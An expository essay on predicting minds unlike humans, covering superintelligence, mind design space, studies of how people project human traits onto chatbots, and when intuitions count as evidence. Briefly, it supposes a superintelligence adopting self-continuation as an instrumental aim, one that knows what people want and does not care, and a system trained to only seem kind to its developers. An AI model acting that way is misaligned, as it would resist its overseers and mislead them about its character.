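# How to reason about agents unlike humans: ignorance, intuition and majority opinion as evidence about superintelligence

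## Why minds unlike ours raise a special problem of evidence

People often predict what others will do, mostly without noticing, and they are fairly good at it. A driver guesses that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait, and a negotiator guesses that the other side will want to save face. They base these guesses on long experience with other people and on being human themselves. An unfamiliar agent is one whose abilities, motives or construction differ so much from a human's that this experience is a doubtful guide to it. Octopuses fit this definition to some degree, and intelligent aliens would fit it more fully. Most writing on the problem concerns artificial intelligence, where the hardest case is superintelligence.

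A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described the idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) traces the current term's usual meaning to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence would surpass the best chemists, generals and lobbyists, all at once, roughly as an adult surpasses a four-year-old.

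An intuition is a judgment that something seems true, reached without conscious inference, as when someone reads a friend's two-word reply and feels at once that the friend is annoyed. A common intuition about superintelligence is that anything clever enough to cure cancer would be too wise to spend its existence counting grains of sand. Intuitions about machines have failed before. In 1989 an interviewer asked the chess champion Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever hold the title, and he answered, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" IBM's Deep Blue won their match in 1997. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), attributes the error to an assumption that a machine would play only mechanical-looking moves. Deep Blue found inspired-looking ones by brute search.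 This one example doesn't show how often such intuitions fail.

An argument from ignorance draws a positive conclusion from a lack of knowledge or evidence. "Nobody has complained about the tap water, so it is clean" is a good argument only if somebody would have noticed a problem. Similarly, not having seen any milk in the fridge is good evidence that there is none if you have searched it, but no evidence if you have not opened it. People on both sides of the debate about superintelligence argue from ignorance. Some say a program in a data centre could not overpower an army because nobody can say how it would, and others say such a program will be lethal because nobody has shown how to make it safe. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, draws on what the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake a state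 of their own knowledge for a property of the thing, as when they treat their failure to understand a phenomenon as a fact about the phenomenon.

### Humans as a small cluster

People tend to predict what another mind will do by imagining being that mind, though nobody expects to learn what a new chemical compound does that way. Yudkowsky's explanation is that humans evolved to model other humans. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human, so the easy method was to use their own brains as a stand-in for the other person's.

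The method works because humans are so alike, and Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for this. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each occurs independently in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) has the complete set. Natural selection has little effect on an adaptation that so rarely works. In a sexually reproducing species, complex adaptations therefore have to be nearly universal, and individuals differ only in comparatively minor ways. People vary in temperament and talent, but people in every known culture feel fear and disgust and show them with the same facial expressions.

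The practical worry does not depend on the evolutionary story, which is an inference, or on whether empathy is the main way of knowing other minds, which philosophers have long disputed (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy covers the dispute). People who predict an agent by using themselves as the model can be accurate only to the extent that the agent resembles them, and they get no warning when it does not. Experiments suggest that people keep using themselves as the model even for a computer that they have just agreed is nothing like a person.

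Yudkowsky and Bostrom both show how little other minds might resemble ours by picturing a map on which every possible mind is a point. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper on the structure of the space of possible minds. Sloman expected that space to have many discontinuities, as Yampolskiy notes in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). On the map, all humans form what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a "small and fairly tight cluster". Bostrom's example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different to us because we judge by the range of existing humans, but someone looking at their two brains on a table might be unable to tell which was whose. Even an alien, as a product of evolution, would probably care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any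 of them.

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, estimates that the number of minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer is roughly two to the trillionth power. Any claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes that the answer to most questions about "AI" may be that it depends on the exact design.

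This argument shows that a feeling of absurdity is not enough to support the claim that no intelligent agent could devote itself to counting sand, since that claim covers every possible mind. But the "chances" here are a count of cases, not a probability. Some claims are true of every possible mind as a matter of logic. For example, no mind can find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. And a property that some possible mind has may never belong to a mind that anyone builds.

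Bostrom is careful on this last point. The paper's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A footnote adds that this concerns logical possibility, and that it may still be hard in practice to give a system some chosen goal. (Whether the sheer number of possible goals tells us anything about the likely ones is a separate argument, with problems of its own.)

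Today's AI assistants begin as language models, programs that learn to continue human documents, so they are not random picks from the space of possible minds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this origin strongly shapes them. To continue a story or a forum quarrel well, a model has to represent the people in it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. The paper cites assistants that say "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. It also cites evidence that models use the same internal representations for the assistant and for characters in text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained further only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave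 no direct information about the assistant, but the characters' traits could still carry over to it.

So present systems are closer to the human cluster than a random point would be, but still outside it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose goals differently from people, and that instructing the models to act as human participants barely reduced the difference. Marks and colleagues themselves list blunders that few people would make, such as a model with advanced mathematical skills stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these to the network's limited ability to play a humanlike character. That may be right, but it makes their account harder to refute. They are unsure how complete the account is, and they leave open whether the network has some agency of its own behind the character.

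Evidence about an unfamiliar mind comes from how it was made and how it behaves. Bostrom suggests three ways we might predict what even a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they meant it to have. If they copied it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And some intermediate aims, such as continuing to exist, help with almost any final goal, so an agent that reasons well is likely to adopt them. Each prediction depends on a premise that somebody has to defend, namely that the designers are competent, that the copy is faithful or that the agent reasons well.

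### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption, common in discussions of superintelligence, that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with mice below people and superintelligent machines above both. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, for example, and familiarity also depends on who "we" are. Strange intelligence, in their terms, combines superhuman skill with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject.

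The case against ranking all minds on a single scale starts from a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and an agent may do very well in some and badly in others. To get a single score, someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Two about equally reasonable schemes could give the same system very different scores, and no fact settles which is right. Using humans as the standard does not help, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. IQ tests do not help either, because their results may correlate with wider abilities in humans but not in other agents.

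Language models' test scores appear to vary along a single dimension more than people's do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models as if they were people taking a battery of tests, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models on five benchmarks. The typical figure for human test batteries is 40 to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Part of the effect comes from pooling early models, which did badly on everything, with later ones that do well. The pattern may also be weakening. On a four-benchmark battery, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, although the 64% figure rests on only four models.

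We can learn a fair amount from a single score about how one language model compares with others, but not about how it compares with a person, because test results may correlate differently in the two populations. The definition of superintelligence still makes sense without a single scale of intelligence. If one agent outdoes another at every task, it ranks ahead however we weight the tasks. Defining superintelligence by "nearly every task" leaves a little room for dispute over the exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an agent is the likely outcome. They expect systems to lead in many things and lag in some for as long as their architecture differs from ours.

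It also matters how a mind differs from ours. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that writers call AI "alien" because of its capabilities, its goals, or ideas that humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once they hear them. They add the possibility of concepts that humans cannot form at all. A mind can be alien in one of these ways but not another. For example, a machine that wants only to count sand has a goal that is easy to state, even if its methods are far beyond us.

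### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre error does not, on its own, show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one brilliant test result does not show that it has broad abilities. In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly such evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Together with the prior, which is the claim's probability before the evidence comes in, it determines the posterior, which is the claim's probability afterwards.

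Suppose a law firm has 100 applicants, 20 of whom could handle a client's case alone. The prior probability that any one applicant is able to do so is 20%. The firm sets a written exam, which 90% of the able applicants pass and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 divided by 10, or 9. Eighteen able applicants and eight others pass, so the posterior probability that someone who passes is able is 18 out of 26, or about 69%.

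Now replace the applicants with a hundred AI systems and keep the prior at 20%. These systems have absorbed every published law exam, and 60% of those that could not handle a case pass anyway. The likelihood ratio drops to 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Eighteen able systems pass along with 48 others, and the posterior is 18 out of 66, about 27%. The same calculation in odds is shorter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

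The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 for the human applicants and from 1:4 to 1.5:4 for the machines. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

The figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases illustrates the special problem that unfamiliar agents raise. The exam and the pass rate among able candidates are the same in both cases, but the pass rate among candidates without the ability is different. Experience with human lawyers can't tell us that second rate for machines, so we have to test machines to find it. Until we do, we don't know the ratio of the two rates, and we can't assume that it is 1 and that the exam is worthless.

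### What it would do, and what to do about it

People who argue about superintelligence often go from what such an agent could do to what it would do, and from there to what we should do about it, without justifying either step. Yudkowsky parodies the first step: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Some people argue in the same way that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, or that we should build one because it could cure diseases. Neither argument shows that the AI would do these things, or what we should do if it would.

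That second jump needs other premises, about what matters, what the alternatives are and who bears the risk. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may want to stop a project, while someone who puts it at 30% may want to go ahead because they think a more reckless rival will otherwise get there first. Neither has made a mistake about probability. They would be making one if they let the stakes change their forecast, by judging an outcome more likely because it would be terrible or less likely because believing in it would be distressing.

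The questions are connected in one way, because people decide which agents to build. Yudkowsky holds that the task is to choose a particular system whose good effects somebody can legitimately vouch for, not to predict what "AIs" will do. A developer making that choice needs to know what the system would do under different designs, and has little use for a forecast about AI in general.

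## How people project human traits onto machines

Most people who wonder what an AI will do have neither watched it for long nor learned how its makers built it, so they rely on what they know about people. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. The form that matters most for forecasting is projection, or predicting another agent's behavior by assuming that it resembles humans or oneself. For example, a person is projecting if they conclude that an AI must resent working without pay because they would resent it themselves.

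### From oneself to the machine

A widely cited theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, summarised in *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010), explains anthropomorphism by three factors. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind when people meet an unknown agent, which *Anthropomorphizing Technology* describes as knowledge of oneself and of humans in general. This knowledge comes to mind more readily when the agent has humanlike features. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, lists a humanlike body, a voice, gestures and apparent membership of one's own group as such features.

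The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict the things they deal with (effectance motivation), and they want company and approval (sociality motivation). A driver whose car stalls for no visible reason may call it stubborn because that seems to explain why it stalled. Someone who lives alone may treat a voice assistant as a friend because they want company.

Wanting to predict a nonhuman agent leads people to treat it as human, and they do this more when they understand it less. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010, *Making Sense by Making Sentient*) found that people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when it seemed unpredictable or when they had more to gain from mastering it.

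People correct for the differences they know about, but usually not enough. Someone who knows how a film ends tends to overestimate how much a first-time viewer suspects. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) studied these corrections in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. Participants took longer to answer that another person would see something differently than that the person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their estimates more egocentric, and incentives for accuracy made them less so. They adjusted too little partly because they stopped as soon as they reached an estimate that seemed plausible. A person predicting an AI in this way would start from what they would do themselves, adjust for the fact that the AI doesn't get tired or hungry, and stop there.

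Psychologists dispute this mechanism. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from a starting point. A person's own knowledge may instead influence the estimate in ways they can't fully correct. Either way, the estimate ends up too close to the person's own view, which is what matters for predictions about machines.

Language models give more humanlike cues than almost any earlier machine, because until recently only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds, because coherent, responsive or emotional wording gives the impression of a mind whether or not there is other evidence of one. Users credited even ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Knowing that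 they are talking to a program may not stop people from forming this impression. Freire and colleagues add that the impression need not be false, and since today's assistants were trained on human text, some humanlike expectations of them will be right.

### The cold and literal machine

People also make the opposite error of assuming that an AI must be cold, literal and rigid, as machines usually are in fiction. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls this mechanomorphism. (Freire and colleagues use the word differently, for seeing machine-like properties in things that are not machines.) One example is an AI that carries on with a task until it wipes out humanity, never knowing that people would have wanted something else. An AI that predicts the world well enough to do that would also know what its operators had meant. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect disaster, but they reject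 this argument for it. They worry that a superintelligence would know what people want and not care. They also reject the story in which AIs take revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes humans vengeful.

The two errors can occur together. In the film *The Matrix*, the machines are supposed to be free of human emotion, yet they find it disgusting.

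The supplement treats the machine stereotype as a form of anthropomorphism in which people imagine a human player and then take away the parts that a machine presumably lacks. Kasparov seems to have done this. In February 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him with no forced way of winning it back. He had thought no computer would do that, and he later called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". A human with no feel for the position would not have found the move, but Deep Blue did not need that feel, just as a robot arm does not need blood. Kasparov was right that such a feel is useful, since today's best chess programs play worse without the neural networks they use to judge a position at sight.

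This diagnosis fits what Kasparov wrote at the time, but the evidence for it consists of anecdotes and films. The supplement also speculates that the stereotype comes from an evolved tendency to divide the world into animals and objects. It cites brain-damaged patients who can no longer recognise animals but still recognise objects, and others with the reverse problem. These cases suggest that the brain handles the two categories separately, but they don't show that the division affects what anyone expects of a chess program.

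### Predicting a chatbot's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, directly measured projection onto a language model. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices for real money. The subjects decided, for example, how many tokens to give to a stranger, how many to stake on a gamble, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, in the same nine problems and a new tenth one when told to decide for a busy human user. Each prediction within 10% of the right answer earned ten cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the subjects did not know this.

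To score the predictions, He and colleagues compared three averages for each problem: the humans' own choice (H), the AI's choice (A) and the humans' prediction of the AI's choice (P). Their measure, relative prediction accuracy, comes to this:

relative prediction accuracy = |P − H| ÷ (|P − H| + |P − A|)

The score is 0 if people predict that the AI will choose exactly as humans do, 1 if they predict its choice correctly, and 0.5 if their prediction is halfway between. When subjects could give away some of 100 tokens, they gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32. It gave 49. The prediction was 4.4 tokens above the human average and 17.3 below the AI's choice, so the score is 4.4 ÷ 21.7, or about 0.20. That was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08. In all nine, the 95% confidence interval was entirely below 0.5. The tenth problem has no score because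 the subjects made no choice themselves.

| Problem | Human choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Stake from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Same gift, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
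| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

The measure ignores direction, so it makes the subjects' predictions for the first gamble look more accurate than they were. They expected the AI to stake more than people do, but it staked far less.

Picturing GPT-4o as the cold machine of fiction would have predicted its behavior no better. It gave strangers nearly twice as much as people did, but cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma only 10% of the time. It was also more sensitive to the odds than people were, staking less than they did on a gamble with an expected gain of 5% and more on one with an expected gain of 25%.

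Subjects' predictions also varied with their own choices. In the simple gift problem, a subject who gave ten tokens more than another predicted on average that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The slope relating predictions to subjects' own choices was positive in all nine problems, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The tenth problem helps check whether subjects were just repeating numbers they remembered from the first part. It asked how much of 200 tokens the AI would give away, and people who had been more generous in the other gift problems predicted a more generous AI. Their choices in any one of those problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in either gamble explained less than 4%.

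He and colleagues combine the two patterns in one equation for what a person expects the AI to choose:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. The subjects had a ρ of roughly 0.15 to 0.5 and an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The paper also uses a theoretical model to examine how such beliefs affect people who can delegate decisions to an AI. In that model, the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, so a person with an r of 0.15 expects only about 2% of the harm that the AI's bias causes, and delegates too much. Improving the AI can even make such a person worse off. If its bias falls from just large enough to deter them to slightly too small to do so, they start delegating to a system that still does worse than they would alone.

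In September 2025 He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new subjects, who predicted the average choices of other people instead of an AI's. These subjects relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier subjects had. The slopes relating subjects' own choices to their predictions were on average 0.87 times as large for the AI as for humans. But the average predictions about humans were much closer to the truth than those about the AI. For the simple gift, for instance, subjects predicted 24 tokens and the true average was 20. The two groups of subjects differed somewhat in their demographics. When everyone predicts from their own case, generous people guess too high and selfish people too low. These errors roughly cancel when the target is the human average, but not when it is a machine whose choices differ from that average.

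People who used AI at least two days a week predicted no more accurately than the rest, and neither did people with paid subscriptions. Neither group relied significantly less on their own choices. The estimate for frequent users is imprecise enough that they could have had a modest benefit, with a slope up to about 0.16 lower than the typical 0.4. The lack of a clear benefit is not very surprising, because using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't show someone how it would split money with a stranger.

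The experiment can't separate projection onto the chatbot from projection onto its user. The chatbot was choosing for a human, and people can reasonably expect a system built to serve them to choose roughly what they would want. Subjects who imagined a user like themselves would therefore have predicted that the chatbot would choose as they would, even if they didn't believe it had humanlike preferences.

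### What people expect a machine to find easy

People also assume that what is difficult for humans is difficult for machines. We usually judge a person's ability by the difficulty of the questions they get right and wrong, so we expect that a student who can do calculus can probably add fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT 3.5. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were uncorrelated with how difficult the questions were for people.

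A group of 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen human would do on a question, and another 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. Expected success fell as questions got harder for humans, but the slope for ChatGPT was about half as steep as the slope for a person (−0.32 against −0.65). The correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero, so participants made some allowance for the machine, but not enough. They then saw the result on another question and revised their prediction. A failure lowered their expectations more if the question was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard. These inferences are sound for a human, because people with low ability are much more likely to fail easy questions. For ChatGPT 3.5, the difficulty of a failed question was no help in predicting its other answers.

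Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether presenting the AI differently would help. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a human or to an AI, and saw the outcome each time. Humans did better on the easy tasks (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, it was a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the chatbot group wanted the AI for every task, compared with 15% of the black-box group, while 55% of the chatbot group and 73% of the black-box group split the tasks correctly. The groups were small, and the difference in correct splits only just reached statistical significance.

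Their field experiment used a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real mistakes it had made. All the answers were equally useless, but some were much stranger than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on baby food is a stranger answer than advice on where to install the seat. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strange mistakes misled people. But the participants had little other evidence about it, so their distrust was not obviously unreasonable.

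Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of subjects, with questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and moral reasoning. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these generalisations from one question to another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, a small language model correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. By the small model's estimate, people had a 46% chance of revising after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

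Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight language models could do. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. It came last for a user who demanded 99% confidence, because people who saw it succeed became too sure that it would succeed on other questions. But the margin was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model), and this comparison used the small model's predictions of people's beliefs, not decisions that people made.

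The results on GPT-4o's generosity, GPT-4's last place, and the lack of correlation between ChatGPT 3.5's mistakes and human difficulty are out of date, because newer systems have long since replaced those models. Dreyfuss and Raux themselves warn against reading the lack of correlation as a description of the best models. The findings about people are more likely to last. People used their own choices and their own sense of difficulty as a guide, whatever the machine was actually like. For this reason, He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist as models improve, whereas the gap between the average prediction and the AI's average choice could close if AI came to behave more as people expect. People may also learn, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time.

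### An experiment in which easy mistakes hardly mattered

The most recent of these experiments found much less projection in people's behavior. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a study done at Microsoft Research, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

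More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than people who had seen it fail on hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference could be due to chance. This result contradicted the prediction the researchers had registered in advance.

The study could have missed a small effect of easy mistakes on bids. The researchers had planned it to detect a difference of about five cents, and two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three. Stated beliefs did change, as participants' general expectations of AI compared less favourably with their earlier ones after errors on easy diagrams. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, although the researchers found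 this only in an exploratory analysis. Regular followers of AI news may already have heard that these systems fail at odd things.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that users care more about how clearly they can see where a tool fails than about whether it fails where a person would. People generally don't mind, for example, that a calculator can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, the pattern of failures was equally easy to see in both conditions. Averaging all bids might also hide some learning, because a person who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the complex ones. Practice alone doesn't remove the problem, since many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still allocated the tasks badly after 60 rounds of feedback, most often when the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner.

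### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Nobody can score forecasts about a superintelligence yet, so relative prediction accuracy can't be measured for one. The figures for chatbots don't transfer, because they depend on how far a particular system's behaviour was from human behaviour, and a superintelligence's could be closer or much further away.

The conditions that encourage projection also apply to superintelligence. A superintelligence would be hard to predict, and people would have a great deal at stake in predicting it. Both conditions increased anthropomorphism in the five studies by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues. It would probably also talk fluently. People thinking about superintelligence today lack the feedback that gave participants in the diagram and delegation experiments a chance to correct themselves.

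Research on religion offers some evidence about how people picture a mind they believe to be far above their own. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked university students what they believed about God and then gave them short stories in which God appeared. In making sense of the stories, the students often used a humanlike God who did not fit their stated beliefs, much as a person can profess that God is everywhere and still picture God arriving. They distorted the stories to fit this God without noticing. Making the students more aware of their theological beliefs changed how much they did this. *The faces of God in America* cites later studies in which people reasoned more egocentrically about God's mind than about other people's.

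The parallel with superintelligence is imperfect because believers have reasons to want God to agree with them, and many religious traditions describe God as a person. A story may also lead readers to imagine a humanlike character, whatever they believe. But the students show that people can sincerely agree that a mind is nothing like ours and still reason as if it were human. Similarly, someone who accepts every argument about the space of possible minds can still expect a superintelligence to get bored of counting sand.

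A forecast about superintelligence that began as projection can still be correct, and whether to discard intuitions with that origin is a separate question. If people project themselves onto a superintelligence as they did onto GPT-4o, generous people will expect it to be more generous than ruthless people will, and some of the disagreement about what it would do will come from differences between the forecasters. Researchers could test this now just by asking people about their own choices and their forecasts, because He and colleagues' slope, unlike their accuracy score, does not depend on what the machine does.

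## When an intuition counts as evidence

An intuition can be evidence even if the person who has it can't explain it. As with any other evidence, its likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports a claim.

Suppose an auction house has 200 paintings, half of them forgeries, and an expert gets an immediate feeling about each one. Eighty of the 100 genuine paintings feel genuine to her, and so do 20 of the 100 forgeries. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so her feeling that a painting is genuine raises the probability that it is from 50% to 80%. A colleague gets the same feeling from 55 of the genuine paintings and 45 of the forgeries. His ratio is about 1.2, so his feeling raises the probability only to 55%, though he may feel just as sure as she does.

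Even the expert's feeling isn't enough to make a very unlikely claim likely. If only 10% of the paintings were genuine, the feeling would raise the probability that a painting is genuine to about 31%.

We often don't know how reliable an intuition is. Suppose a new employee is equally likely to be as good as the expert or to be guessing. If he is guessing, half the paintings of each kind will feel genuine to him. If we average the two possibilities, a genuine painting has a 65% chance of feeling genuine to him and a forgery has a 35% chance, so his feeling raises the probability that a painting is genuine from 50% to 65%. But if he is equally likely to be as good as the expert or to be wrong as often as she is right, both chances are 50% and his feeling is not evidence. We should therefore give an untested intuition some weight only if we have a reason to think it is better than chance.

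### Where skilled intuition comes from

Practice is one reason to trust an intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected their views to conflict but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. On this view, intuition is just recognition, as when a child recognises a dog without being able to say how.

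Their examples include nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did it. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and found a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on experience with adults would have misread them.

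Stock picking fails the regularity condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too, since experts have done no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead, as in a story Kahneman and Klein repeat about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

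Intuitions about superintelligence clearly fail the practice condition, because nobody can check predictions about a superintelligence yet. Its behaviour might well be regular. For example, if it reasons well, it will probably avoid plans that obviously defeat its own goals. But a regularity only helps people who have had the chance to learn it.

People who work with AI systems every day get feedback, and some of them are probably good at guessing which requests a particular model will handle badly, but that skill may not extend to other judgments about AI. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they think is the rule. A financial analyst may judge a firm's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kasparov developed his feel for chess positions through decades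 of wins and losses, but he had no such practice to support his feeling that a computer would never beat him.

Practice with AI could even resemble the typhoid case. Suppose developers train a system by rewarding answers that seem kind to them. They will see many kind answers and may come to feel that the system is kind, but a system that had only learned what pleases them would have given the same answers.

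Confidence doesn't help much in telling good intuitions from bad ones. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he knew how each one would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. A detailed and consistent story about a superintelligence can therefore feel convincing even if every part of it is a guess.

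People without the relevant skill still get intuitions, often by answering an easier question. When people are told that Julie read fluently at four and asked to guess her university grades, most think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. People asked what a superintelligence would want may similarly answer what a very clever person would want. Kahneman and Klein claim that such intuitions deserve less trust than those that come from specific experience, not that they are always wrong.

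### The challenge to philosophers' intuitions

The nurses found out within days whether they had been right. Philosophers often use intuitions that nobody can check in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes several imagined cases they rely on. In one, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor and transplanting her organs. Many philosophers count the feeling that this would be wrong as evidence against the theory that the right action is whichever one produces the most well-being. People argue about superintelligence in a similar way when they imagine a brilliant machine counting sand and feel that no such machine could exist.

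In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins objected that nobody can calibrate these intuitions. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at things whose size and shape people already knew. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins held that in a similar test for intuitions, the correct answers can't come from intuition or any other source that needs calibrating, and the test can't use cases where everyone already agrees. He concluded that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless", because only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could supply such answers, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need intuitions.

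Jonathan Weinberg made a less demanding objection in 2007. He accepted that every source of evidence is sometimes wrong and that we can't prove any of them reliable without circular reasoning, but he asked whether we can detect and correct a source's errors. If a shape at dusk looks like a man, we can walk closer and see that it is a coat on a post. Philosophers have no comparable way to catch a mistaken intuition about an imagined case, and people mostly don't notice the influences psychologists have found, such as the wording of the case. Weinberg called sources like this "hopeless" and thought we should not trust them even if they happen to be basically reliable.

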